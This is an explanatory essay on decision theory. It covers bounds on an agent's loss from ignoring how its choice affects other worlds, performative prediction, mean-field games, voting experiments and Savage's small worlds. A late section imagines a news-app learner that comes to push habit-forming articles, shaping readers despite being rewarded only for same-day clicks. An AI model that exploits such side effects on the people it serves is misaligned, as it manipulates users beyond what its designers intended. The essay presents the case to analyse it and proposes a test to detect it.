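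## How much dependence can an agent ignore before it chooses badly?

Garrabrant allowed that orthogonality may hold only approximately, but he did not estimate how much an agent could lose by relying on the approximation. We derive our own bound here by extending the algebra that showed why an agent loses nothing by ignoring worlds its choice doesn't affect at all. Researchers in machine learning, planning and game theory have proved more specific bounds for agents that treat their surroundings as independent of their actions.

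### A bound on the loss

Suppose an agent has observed E, which had probability p, and picks the option a that is best in the worlds where E holds. Suppose also that its choice doesn't affect p, but can change the expected utility of the other worlds by at most d. By not choosing some other option b, the agent gives up

EU(b) − EU(a) = (1 − p) × (V(b, not E) − V(a, not E)) − p × (V(a, E) − V(b, E)).

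The bracket multiplied by 1 − p is at most d. The bracket multiplied by p is a's lead over b in the worlds where E holds, and it can't be negative because a is best there. The loss is therefore at most (1 − p)d. If p times a's lead over every other option in the worlds where E holds is greater than (1 − p)d, a is also the best option overall and the agent loses nothing.

In the small game with the consolation prize, buying the ticket yields 1 unit more than refusing if the coin lands heads. If the coin is fair, the organiser could pay refusers almost 1 unit more than buyers on tails, and the agent would still be right to buy. But if the coin had only a 0.01 chance of landing heads, paying refusers just over 0.01 units more on tails would make buying a mistake. An agent that has just seen something it thought unlikely should be more careful about ignoring the worlds where it didn't happen,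 because those worlds had most of the probability.

The choice may also affect how likely E is. Suppose the probability of E stays within h of p whichever option the agent takes, and no option's value in the E worlds differs from its value in the other worlds by more than R. Moving a probability of h from one group of worlds to the other then changes an option's expected utility by at most hR. This could make the chosen option worse and a rejected one better, so we add it twice:

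loss ≤ (1 − p)d + 2hR.

We can compare this bound with the agent's losses in two earlier examples, taking p as 0.5 in both. When the organiser made heads 0.9 likely for buyers and 0.1 likely for refusers, h was 0.4 and R was 2, so the bound is 1.6 units. The agent lost 0.7 units. In the game with transparent boxes and a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, h was 0.49 and R was $1,000,000, so the bound is $980,000. The agent that took both boxes got $979,010 less than the better policy would have, which is almost the maximum loss.

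The agent needs only upper limits on d, h and R to use the bound, but finding them requires some knowledge of the worlds it wants to ignore. The bound also measures the loss by the probabilities the agent had before its observation, so someone who thinks an agent should care only about the worlds it hasn't ruled out will not count this as a loss.

### A predictor that is barely better than chance

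In counterfactual mugging, with $100 at stake on heads and $10,000 on tails, Omega has so far always predicted correctly. Suppose instead that it is right with probability q, whatever the agent would do. On tails, an agent that would pay gets $10,000q on average. An agent that would refuse gets $10,000(1 − q), because Omega sometimes mistakes it for one that would pay. The difference is

d = $10,000 × (2q − 1).

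Since the coin is fair, refusing is the better policy only if d is less than the $100 that refusing saves on heads. d is that small only if Omega is right less than 50.5 per cent of the time.

| How often Omega is right | Value of d | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | none |
| 50.5% | $100 | none |
| 51% | $200 | $50 |
| 60% | $2,000 | $950 |
| 99% | $9,800 | $4,850 |

The agent should pay even if Omega is right only 51 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Such weak dependence matters because the prize is a hundred times the cost. If the prize were $1,000,000, refusing would be best only if Omega were right less than 50.005 per cent of the time. In the game with transparent boxes, taking only the full box is the better policy if the predictor is right more than about 50.025 per cent of the time.

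A dependence this small is hard to detect from experience. An agent would need a record of about 40,000 predictions before the gap between 50 and 50.5 per cent reached two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. For the million-dollar prize, it would need about 400 million. So even a long record with no sign of dependence may not justify ignoring the tails worlds.

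### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. The usual way to cope is *retraining*, in which the bank repeatedly fits a new model to the data gathered under the previous one and deploys it. Each time, the bank picks the model that would do best if the data stayed the same, in effect assuming that the data don't depend on its choice.

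We add numbers to one of their examples, a biased coin. The predictor sees a signal X, which is either 1 or −1, and predicts that the coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + θX, where it can choose θ. The true probability of heads is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.1θX, so choosing a larger θ makes the coin more biased. The predictor aims to minimize its average squared error.

If the predictor starts with θ = 0 and retrains, θ becomes 0.2, then 0.22, then 0.222, and approaches 0.2222. This value is *performatively stable*, meaning that the model is the best one for the data it produces. When X is 1, for instance, it predicts heads with probability 0.722, which is then the true probability. But the average squared error is lowest at θ = 0.25, where it is 0.2000, compared with 0.2006 at the stable value. With θ = 0.25, the predictor is slightly overconfident, since it predicts 0.75 when the true probability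 is 0.725, but it also makes the coin easier to predict.

The predictor loses very little here by ignoring the influence, and if we halve the influence, the loss falls to about a fifth. When an agent can adjust its choice smoothly, its loss is nearly flat around the best choice, so a small error in the choice adds disproportionately little loss. An agent that chooses between a few separate options, as in counterfactual mugging, has no such flat region.

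For the general case, Perdomo and colleagues call the data *ε-sensitive* if changing the model's parameters by some distance changes the distribution of the data by at most ε times that distance. They measure the change in the data by how far one would have to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining then converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β,

where γ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters change, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The stable model's parameters are within 2Lε/γ of the best ones, where L is how fast the loss can change with the data.

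If the influence is stronger than this, retraining may never settle. One of the paper's examples can be read as a traffic forecast. Drivers avoid the road, leaving it empty, if the forecast probability of a jam is at least 0.5, and otherwise they all take the road and it jams. A forecaster that retrains on each outcome alternates between predicting 1 and 0, and is wrong every time.

Retraining may not settle even when the model's influence is weak, because the loss also has to be curved. In another example, the model picks θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is proportional to y × θ. Retraining then makes θ jump between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is, although the best choice is 0. But the loss at 1 or −1 exceeds the loss at 0 only by an amount proportional to ε. So an agent that ignores a weak dependence can be as far as possible from the best choice and still do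 only slightly worse.

A survey with the same main title, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), relates the loss to the power of whoever makes the prediction. A firm's *performative power* is the largest average change it can cause in the data of the people it deals with. If the firm picks the best model for current data, its extra loss from ignoring its influence is at most its performative power multiplied by a constant that depends on how sensitive its loss is to the data. The term 2hR in our bound likewise multiplies how far the choice can move the probabilities by how much is at stake. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm with no performative power to a *price taker* in economics, a trader too small to affect the market price. A traffic service with millions of users is more like a price maker, a trader large enough to affect that price.

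In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) argues that in practice a model's influence is often too large to treat as a small error. He shows that retraining can still converge if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. His example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose visitors would watch a video for 4 minutes based on its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds 3 more. If the platform simply retrains, its predictions grow without limit. Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions. With a suitable penalty, each new prediction is (4 + 3 × the old prediction)/7, and the predictions converge to 1 minute.

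The actual watch time is then 4 + 3 × 1 = 7 minutes, so the prediction is far too low. Convergence is therefore not evidence that ignoring the influence does little harm. If the influence and the penalty are the same for every video, the platform will at least rank the videos by quality. Hardt also shows that the platform could measure its influence by comparing three successive models to see how much of one round's change carries over to the next. This works only if nothing else changes between the rounds.

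### Leaving out most of a system

A planner may know that the rest of the world affects it and still not want to model the rest in detail. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, give the example of a rover crossing a planet towards a target. A satellite sometimes sends the rover a route plan, which makes each step more likely to succeed. Whether the satellite sends a plan can depend on the satellite's battery, its other tasks and the needs of other rovers.

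The rover can leave all of this out. In *influence-based abstraction*, it keeps a local model of its position and whether it has a plan, and summarises everything else by the probability that the satellite will send a plan next. In this example, that probability depends only on when plans were available in the past. If the rover has exactly the right probability for every possible history, it can plan in the local model without loss. But the number of histories can grow exponentially with time, so in practice the rover has to approximate.

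Congeduti and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most

2n²M × error,

where n is the number of steps and M is the size of the largest reward or penalty. The error is the sum of the differences between the estimated and true probabilities, for whichever step and history makes this sum largest. The number of steps appears squared because the planner can make a mistake at every step, and each mistake can affect all the steps that follow.

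This bound is often too loose to be useful. Suppose the rover makes 10 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, and estimates the probability of a plan as 0.65 when it is 0.6. The probabilities of a plan and of no plan are each wrong by 0.05, so the total error is 0.1 and the bound is 20. But no two policies can differ by more than 20 anyway. With n steps, the bound is useful only if the error is smaller than 1/n.

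Congeduti and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative, since it assumes the worst possible error at every step. They tested the method on the rover, on a traffic light in a network of four intersections, and on two firefighters protecting three houses. In each case they trained a neural network to predict the outside influence. The policies improved as the network's average error fell, and the rover's became nearly optimal after six passes through the training data. This suggests that a small average error may be enough for good decisions in practice, but three small test problems can't rule out cases where a rare error leads to a much worse result.

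In the traffic example, a planner could easily overlook that some of the cars its light lets through affect the other lights and later return from another direction. A planner that treats incoming traffic as unaffected by its own signals is assuming orthogonality, and the same bound applies to its loss.

### Taking the crowd as given

Economists often assume that buyers and sellers are price takers. To estimate how much profit a seller loses by acting as one, suppose n identical sellers face a price of 100 minus their average output, and producing q units costs q²/2. A price taker produces until the cost of one more unit equals the price. If every seller does this, each produces 50 units at a price of 50 and earns 1,250.

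A seller that accounted for its own effect on the price would produce slightly less than the others. In this market, with n sellers, its profit would rise by a fraction of 1/(n(n + 2)), which is 33 per cent for a single seller, 0.8 per cent with 10 sellers and 0.01 per cent with 100. The seller's influence on the price falls in proportion to 1/n, but its loss from ignoring that influence falls faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n², because output is another choice that can vary smoothly.

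Mathematicians have extended this idea to *mean-field games*, in which many similar players each respond to the behaviour of the whole crowd. Each player chooses the best strategy for a given pattern of crowd behaviour, and in equilibrium those strategies together produce that pattern. This equilibrium is much easier to calculate than an exact one between thousands of individuals. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026) reviews results showing that a player in a large crowd can gain little by departing from such a strategy. For a broad class of games with n players, the possible gain falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many players. The gain falls more slowly than in our market partly because a finite crowd varies randomly around the pattern that each player takes as given.

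A player can't tell from the rate alone how many players there have to be. For one class of games, *Linear Quadratic Extended Mean Field Games and Control Problems* (2023) multiplies 1/√(N − 1), where N is the number of players, by an expression that grows with the randomness in the game and the size of the player's moves. In *Mean-field games among teams* (2023), the bound is a sum over time steps, so a longer game allows a larger total error. *Mean-Field Games with Differing Beliefs for Algorithmic Trading* (2018) shows that a trader's possible gain from deviating becomes as small as we like if there are enough traders.

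Most of these results limit only the average gain, so the gain could still be large for a few players or in rare situations. Djete and Touzi prove limits that hold for every player, whatever its starting position, but they need stronger assumptions about how smoothly the game responds to the crowd. Under more standard assumptions, their limit covers only players whose starting positions are not too extreme, though the range of positions it covers widens as the crowd grows.

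### Small effects that add up

An election result changes abruptly at a tie, so a single vote can decide it, though the chance of this is very small. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates that chance for the 2008 US presidential election, using polls taken shortly before it. For each state, the paper multiplies the probability that the state is necessary for a national win by the probability that its vote is tied if the state is necessary. The average chance that one vote would decide the election was about 1 in 60 million. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, it was about 1 in 10 million.

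Suppose a win for the better candidate is worth $100 to each of about 300 million Americans. A voter who cares only about their own $100 can ignore the effect of their vote, which is worth far less than a cent to them. A voter with the same influence who cares about everyone has $30 billion at stake, so a one in 60 million chance of deciding the election is worth $500. In the four states where a vote mattered most, that chance is higher and worth $3,000.

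A larger electorate doesn't necessarily make a vote less valuable to someone who cares about everyone. *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, presents a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord. Assuming that the probabilities of the possible vote shares have a single peak, Ord shows that the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters, unless the result is a foregone conclusion. This chance may shrink as the electorate grows, but the number of people who benefit grows in proportion.

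The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that it is a mistake to ignore very small chances when they affect very many people or when people take them very many times. He imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If 100 reactors each have 1,000 components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, the engineers run that risk a million times in ten days. The chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is about 63 per cent.

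Losses from ignored dependence can add up over many choices. An agent that refuses to pay an Omega that is right 51 per cent of the time loses $50 on average, so over 1,000 separate games it can expect to lose $50,000. Errors that are as likely to help as to harm grow more slowly because they partly cancel. A thousand independent $50 errors in random directions typically produce a net gain or loss of about $1,600.

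Parfit makes a similar point about effects that are too small to notice. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one button makes, but together the torturers cause severe pain. A torturer who rounds his effect on each victim down to zero concludes that he does no harm, even though his effects add up to as much suffering as if he had severely tortured one victim. In our bound, d is the total change in value, so an agent that cares about many people has to add up its effects on all of them before deciding that d is small.

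This answer assumes that pain can get worse by an amount nobody notices. Parfit was inclined to think it can, but many people disagree. On their view, no single torturer makes anyone's pain worse, so adding up a torturer's own effects can't explain why he acts wrongly. Parfit thought it was safer to say that each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group whose members together cause great suffering.

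In another of his examples, which doesn't depend on anything about pain, five people stand on a platform, and their weight raises a lift that saves a hundred miners. Four people would have been enough. Given what the others do, each person's presence makes no difference, so by our bound each would lose nothing by leaving. But if all five reason this way and leave, the miners die. The bound holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, so it doesn't measure what happens when everyone ignores the same dependence.

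The sellers in our market are in a similar position. With 100 sellers, each loses only 0.01 per cent of its profit by ignoring its influence on the price. If each cut its output to about 33 units, each would earn about 1,667 instead of 1,250, although buyers would pay more. Almost all the benefit of one seller cutting its output goes to the other 99, and a seller that cares only about its own profit doesn't count that benefit.

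Parfit later changed his mind about groups. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together, and he defended judging each act by its own consequences. If he was right, someone on the platform should consider how likely the others are to leave. If there is a 1 per cent chance that exactly one of the other four will leave, staying saves one life on average.

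## Do people and learning systems use the assumption correctly?

Economists have run very small elections in the laboratory to test whether people follow the usual advice to voters, which is to consider only the case where their own vote decides the result.

### Voting as if the vote mattered

In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012), each subject votes alongside two computers on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar. The subject knows how many of the ten balls in the jar are red and how many are blue, but only the computers see the drawn ball. If it is red, both computers vote Red. If it is blue, each computer votes Blue with a probability that the subject knows, and otherwise votes Red. The subject wins $2 if the majority votes for the ball's colour.

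The subject should always vote Blue. If the ball is red, the computers already form a majority for Red, and the subject wins either way. The vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. In terms of Definition 46, the subject observes that the computers disagree, because the vote doesn't affect whether they disagree, and doesn't affect the payment if they agree.

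Suppose six of the ten balls are red and each computer votes Blue on a blue ball with probability 0.9. The subject then wins with probability 0.996 by voting Blue and 0.924 by voting Red. The gap of 0.072 is the probability that the vote is decisive, so voting Red costs about 14 cents on average.

In this experiment, 118 subjects played 45 rounds with different jars and voting rules. In some rounds, Esponda and Vespa swapped the colours in the computers' rule, so a subject couldn't succeed by always voting for the same colour. Only about 10 per cent voted correctly from the start. By round 40, 47 per cent of the subjects who learned the result of each round voted correctly, compared with 19 per cent of those who didn't.

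Most of the others voted for the more common colour in the jar, for the colour the computers were more likely to choose, or for a mixture of the two. These subjects failed to set aside the worlds in which their vote had no effect. If most of the balls are red, voting Red seems sensible because the ball is probably red, but the vote has no effect in the worlds where the ball is red.

Hints rarely led subjects to vote correctly. Esponda and Vespa asked them how likely the ball was to be blue if the computers disagreed, and later whether their vote could change the majority if the ball was red. The subjects played four more rounds after each question. Of the 76 who were still voting incorrectly before each question, the first question led one to vote correctly and the second led five. A written explanation of the right answer helped more, but about four in ten subjects still made at least one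 mistake in the next four rounds.

A separate group of 58 subjects saw the computers' votes before casting their own. About three-quarters of them voted correctly when the computers disagreed, so they could work out what a disagreement revealed about the ball. After 93 such rounds, Esponda and Vespa asked the same subjects to advise someone who would vote without seeing the computers' votes. Only 21 per cent gave the right advice in all three cases they considered.

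This comparison makes two other explanations less likely. If subjects had misunderstood the computers' rule, seeing the votes would not have helped so much. And if they had voted carelessly because a single vote rarely matters, the subjects who saw the votes should have been careless too, since they had learned from experience how rarely the computers disagreed.

### Is it enough to know when a choice matters?

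Someone might vote incorrectly because they haven't noticed that their vote matters only when the computers disagree, or they might know this and still not consider what they would do in that case. Esponda and Vespa (2023) tried to separate these possibilities in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*.

In one experiment, each subject voted alongside two computers on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of seven white balls and three black ones. Both computers voted White if the ball was white, and they split their votes if it was black. A subject who voted Black was therefore certain to win $5, while one who voted White won only if the ball was white. Yet 84.8 per cent of subjects voted White, giving up a sure $5 for a 70 per cent chance of it.

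Another group learned exactly when their vote would matter and what they would receive if it did not. Of these subjects, 77.5 per cent still voted White, which was not a statistically significant improvement. A third group had to choose how to vote if their vote mattered, before knowing whether it did. In this group, the share voting White fell to 46 per cent.

So asking people to imagine being in the relevant worlds produced most of the improvement, and telling them which worlds were relevant produced little. The group that received only the information came from a different university, but the result held after Esponda and Vespa adjusted for differences between the students. Nearly half of the third group still gave the wrong answer, even though the question almost gave away the right one.

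The same method reduced mistakes in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A subject who won received $5.50 minus the price, and one who lost received $3. The only rival, a computer, was equally likely to bid $0.50, $4.50 or $8.50, and the subject could bid any whole number of dollars from 1 to 8. The subject always beat the computer's lowest bid and always lost to its highest, so the choice mattered only when the computer bid $4.50. Winning against that bid earned $1, less than the $3 for losing, so the subject should have bid $4 or less. In the usual version, 32.3 per cent of subjects bid too much. When Esponda and Vespa asked subjects to choose a bid for the case in which it mattered, 12.9 per cent bid too much.

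But the method did not generally reduce the pattern that Allais described, in which people's preference between two lotteries depends on a prize they would get either way. Either that pattern or the less common reverse one appeared in 19.1 per cent of subjects in the usual version and 28.6 per cent when they had to suppose that their choice mattered, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With real prizes of $10 and $20 instead of imaginary millions, the figure was about 40 per cent in each version, but a longer experiment with prizes of up to $50 did find a reduction.

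Some of these people may care about what they would have received in worlds their choice doesn't affect, as the mother with one treat did. The total also doesn't show that people's answers changed in both directions. Of the 131 people who answered both versions, some stopped violating Savage's principle when asked to suppose that their choice mattered, while others started. We should therefore be careful about treating every failure to ignore unaffected worlds as a mistake in reasoning.

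### Uncertainty or too many cases?

Seeing the computers' votes makes the problem easier because the subject has fewer cases to consider and knows which one is actual. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) separated these two effects in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, using a problem about buying a company.

The company is worth either 20 or 120 to its owner, with equal probability, and 50% more to the buyer. The buyer makes an offer without knowing the value, and the owner sells if the offer is at least what the company is worth to them. In a second version, there is no uncertainty. Two companies are for sale, one worth 20 and the other 120, and the buyer makes a single offer that applies to both.

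| Offer | Gain on the company worth 20 | Gain on the company worth 120 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 120 | −90 | 60 | −30 |

In the first version, the buyer receives twice the gain from one of the two columns, chosen at random. In the second, the buyer receives the total of the two gains. Each offer therefore has the same average value in both versions, so an offer of 20 is better unless the buyer likes risk a great deal.

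Martínez-Marquina and colleagues recruited subjects online, 188 for the uncertain version and 183 for the certain one. Subjects played 20 rounds in which the lower value was the better offer, then five in which the two values were close together and the higher one was better. They counted as reasoning correctly if they made the right offer in the last five of those 20 rounds and in all five later ones. Only 19.5 per cent did so in the uncertain version, compared with 41.5 per cent in the certain one.

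A taste for risk does not seem to explain the gap. In the final five rounds, the higher offer was best for everyone, whatever their attitude to risk, yet the gap was about as large. The gap also hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for subjects' choices between lotteries with the same gains and losses.

Other subjects bid for a single company whose value they knew. Comparing all three versions, Martínez-Marquina and colleagues attribute about half of the difficulty to uncertainty and the rest to having more than one case to consider. This share may depend on how strictly one defines success. According to the paper's *Online Appendices*, 43 per cent of individual offers were at the lower value under uncertainty and 54 per cent without it, a smaller gap than the one between consistent subjects.

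The choice of offer in this problem matters whichever value the company has, so neither case could be set aside. The experiment therefore tests whether people can think through several cases and add up the results, rather than whether they can recognise which cases to drop. But an agent may have to think through the cases before it can recognise which ones to drop. When subjects wrote advice for a future buyer, those in the version without uncertainty were much more likely to mention all four combinations of value and offer, which suggests that uncertainty stops some people from going through the cases at all.

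People may also learn too little from cases they imagine. In an experiment by Aina, Amelio and Bruett, people treated hypothetical evidence as less informative than it was.

Subjects did better in some other experiments. Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021), in *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory*, studied games in which one player knows something the other does not, so that the informed player's actions can reveal it. Subjects behaved very differently when neither player had such knowledge, which suggests that many of them considered what the other's actions would reveal. More of them did so when they knew how the other player would behave. Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, found that many subjects in several jury-voting games acted as if they reasoned from the case in which their vote was decisive. In one variation they largely failed to do this, perhaps because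 the other voters followed a counterintuitive strategy.

### Acting as if a choice had an effect

The voters who chose the more common colour gave weight to worlds their vote could not affect. People can also act as though their choice affects something it cannot.

Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma gets 3 units if both cooperate and 1 if both compete. If only one competes, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Competing is better by 2 units if the other player cooperates and by 1 unit if the other competes. Savage's sure-thing principle therefore implies that a player who doesn't know the other's choice and cannot influence it should compete.

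Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found that many people compete when they know the other player's choice, whether it was to compete or to cooperate, but cooperate when they don't know it. A wish to return a favour does not explain this pattern well, because these people compete even when they know the other player has cooperated.

Shafir and Tversky's explanation involves *quasi-magical thinking*, their term for acting as if one's own choice could influence the other player's. Once a player knows the other's move, there is nothing left to influence, so the reason to cooperate disappears.

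Some similar evidence comes from outside games. Arad's paper on magical thinking describes an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky (1984) in which people taking a medical test chose actions associated with a favourable diagnosis, such as a strong heart, although those actions could not affect their health. Their choices resemble refusing to smoke in the story of the lesion, where smoking is a sign of poor health but does no harm.

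*The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* suggests another explanation, which doesn't require people to act as if they had any such influence. People may have one good reason to choose something if an event occurs and a different good reason if it doesn't. When they don't know whether the event occurs, neither reason clearly applies, and they are often reluctant to think through both cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player might compete against a competitor to avoid being exploited, and against a cooperator to get the largest prize. A player who doesn't know the other's move may have no clear reason to compete, and may be more persuaded by the thought that both would do well by cooperating.

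Comparing a human opponent with a machine that moves at random would test the two explanations better than asking players to choose separately for each possible move by the other. Both explanations predict that choosing separately would reduce cooperation, because it gives players a clear reason in each case and removes any sense of influence. If people cooperate because they act as if the other player will follow their lead, they should cooperate less with the machine. If they just find it hard to choose without knowing the other's move, the machine should make less difference. But people might also cooperate less with the machine because they don't care whether it does well.

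The pattern may not be a mistake. Suppose a player believes that the other will make the same choice with probability q. On evidential decision theory, cooperating is then worth 3q and competing is worth q + 5(1 − q), so the player should cooperate if q is more than about 0.71. Once the player knows the other's move, their own choice provides no further evidence about it, and they should compete. Shafir and Tversky observed this pattern, which also matches what evidential theory recommended for the opaque and transparent boxes.

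A causal theorist would still call cooperating a mistake. But to show that subjects had made a mistake by their own standards, an experimenter would need to know how similar they believed the other player was to them.

### What a learner can discover from its rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. A simple *value-based* learner records the average reward following each action and usually picks the action with the highest average. It occasionally picks at random to keep learning about the others.

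Such a learner relies on whatever relation between actions and rewards appears in its experience, so it does not need to be told whether its choice affects the rest of the world. Small examples show that it can therefore behave quite differently in problems that look alike.

Suppose the learner faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, with a predictor that is right about each choice 99 per cent of the time. The average reward from each option will approach the value that evidential theory gives it, so the learner will take one box, although it does not reason about causes or evidence.

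Now suppose the predictor knows only how likely the learner is to take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. If the learner picks at random a tenth of the time and otherwise takes one box, it takes one box 95 per cent of the time. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.95 whichever action the learner takes, so one-boxing brings an average of $950,000 and two-boxing $951,000. Given enough rounds, the learner's recorded average will be higher for two-boxing, so it cannot settle on one-boxing.

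When the learner switches to two-boxing, the predictor starts leaving the box empty. The average for two-boxing falls, and the learner may switch back for a while. But if it two-boxes for long enough, the averages approach $50,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing, so it keeps two-boxing. It can therefore end up earning about $51,000 a round, although one-boxing, which it cannot settle on, would earn about $950,000.

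The learner goes wrong because it compares actions while its policy stays fixed. Each comparison is correct but leaves out how changing the policy would affect the predictor. A learner could avoid this error by following each of several policies for many rounds and comparing their total rewards.

In other problems, a value-based learner never settles on one choice. Suppose it has to choose between Damascus and Aleppo every day, and Death always goes to whichever city the learner currently favours. If it kept favouring Aleppo, its average reward for Aleppo would fall towards zero, while its occasional random trips to Damascus would all succeed. It would then switch to favouring Damascus, where the same thing would happen. If it chooses at random a tenth of the time, it escapes on only 5 per cent of days. It would escape on half of all days if it tossed a coin each time, but it always goes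 back to favouring the city with the higher average.

### Effects on tomorrow's data

The designer of a learning system may want it to ignore some of its effects. Suppose a news app chooses each day between ordinary articles and habit-forming ones. The habit-forming articles get 1 fewer click per reader on the day they appear, but 3 more the next day. The designer doesn't want the app to change its readers' habits, so he or she rewards each choice only with that day's clicks. This looks like a way to make the app treat tomorrow's readers as unaffected by its choice.

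It works if the app chooses independently each day while learning. Yesterday's choice then adds the same number of clicks on average to both of today's options, and the average reward for the habit-forming articles is 1 click lower.

But suppose the app tends to repeat itself, and makes the same choice as the day before with probability s. If it shows both kinds of article equally often, the difference in average reward between habit-forming and ordinary articles is

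3 × (2s − 1) − 1.

This is positive if s is more than two-thirds. With s = 0.9, habit-forming articles seem better by 1.4 clicks, because they usually appear on days when having shown them the day before brings in extra clicks. The app credits the extra clicks to today's article, so it learns to influence its readers even though nobody rewarded it for doing so.

Independent choices would remove this correlation, but the effect can return if the designer selects among several learners. Suppose ten copies of the app each serve their own readers for 30 days, and the designer keeps the copy with the most clicks. Compared with a copy that never shows habit-forming articles, one that shows them every day gets 1 fewer click per reader on the first day and 2 more on each of the other 29, or 57 more in total. The designer is therefore selecting for effects on later days, even if every copy learned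 only from same-day clicks.

These examples show what simple learners can do under stated conditions, but they aren't evidence of how often real systems do it. The designer could test whether the app's choices affect its future data by assigning the habit-forming articles to randomly chosen days and comparing the clicks on the days that follow. If the articles raise later clicks, the designer can check whether the app's training rewards that effect.

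## Which parts of the world can an agent with limited resources leave out?

The designer of the news app can run an experiment because there is one suspected effect to test. A *bounded agent*, which has limited time, memory or computing power, leaves out far more than it could test, mostly without noticing. Savage intended his theory for decisions from which somebody has already left out most of the world, but putting the missing parts back can change the answer.

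### Small worlds

Savage's *grand world* describes everything that could matter to the agent in full detail, while a *small world* includes only a few distinctions. He explained the need for small worlds with two proverbs. An agent that "looks before it leaps" decides at the start what it will do in every contingency, and so chooses a whole policy. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to demand this in the grand world, since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People therefore also "cross that bridge when they come to it": they consider only a problem small enough to think through in advance.

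In *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, Kim (2012) gives an example in which a missing detail matters. Carl has inherited enough money to go snorkelling in the Maldives, but not enough to climb Mount Everest. He can take the trip, or invest the money and climb Everest if the investment works. Suppose Everest is worth 10 units to him, the Maldives 5 and staying at home nothing, and the investment works with probability 0.6. Investing then has an expected value of 6, so Carl should invest.

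Now Carl considers whether he would reach the summit. If he would reach it only in good weather, which has a probability of 0.5, and an Everest trip without the summit is worth just 2, then the Everest trip is worth 6 on average and investing is worth 3.6. He should go to the Maldives.

James Joyce answers that the two descriptions need not disagree. If we set the utility of each coarse outcome to the probability-weighted average utility of the detailed outcomes it contains, a suitable version of expected utility theory gives the same result at both levels. Carl's mistake was to give the Everest trip a utility of 10 instead of 6. So a small world can give an exact evaluation, but to find the 6, Carl has to think about the weather and the summit, the details he left out.

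Averaging also works only for an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose a very cautious agent, which judges each option by its worst outcome, must choose between the Everest trip and a trip worth exactly 5. Everest looks better in the coarse description, which treats it as a certain 6, but the agent should refuse it because its worst outcome in the detailed description is 2.

A small world can lead an agent to the right choices while giving it the wrong probabilities. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be dry or wet, and an ice cream is worth 3 units on a dry day and 1 on a wet day. A voucher for an ice cream valid only on a dry day is then worth 1.5, and one valid only on a wet day is worth 0.5. If "an ice cream" is a single outcome with a utility of 2 in the small world, these voucher values imply that a dry day has a probability of 0.75. This error doesn't affect the agent's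 choices while ice creams are the only prizes. But if the agent uses 0.75 to evaluate a bet that wins 1 unit of money on a dry day and loses 2 on a wet one, it will accept because it expects to gain 0.25, when it should expect to lose 0.5.

### When is a small world good enough?

Some writers have concluded that Savage's theory has a narrow scope. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, calls a world small if an agent can always think its decisions through before acting, and large if some problems can't be dealt with until they arise. He argues that we need to look beyond Bayesian decision theory, which uses expected utility and the agent's own probabilities, to decide rationally in large worlds. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts two manufacturers. One can use geometry to prove which can needs the least tin for a given amount of soup, while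 the other is designing a flight control system, whose operating conditions are too complex and uncertain for a proof that any design is best.

*Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* (Drechsler 2012) distinguishes three ways in which a problem can fail to fit a small world. The agent may be unable to give the states definite probabilities, it may not know what an act would lead to in a given state, or its list of states may be incomplete, as it was for the updateless driver who had never thought of crazy predictors.

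Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that people construct small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they use in them. He treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the agent's problem to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be good or bad, and sometimes another kind of argument is better. An agent that ignores the tails worlds also relies on an analogy with an ordinary coin toss, in which nobody pays for what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

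Kim objects to treating the grand world even as an ideal. An agent needs beliefs and desires about outcomes before it can make them consistent, and nobody can grasp a complete description of the world well enough to have beliefs or desires about it. According to Kim, human agents therefore have no standard of better and worse to fall short of in the grand world, whereas in chess a best strategy exists even if nobody can compute it.

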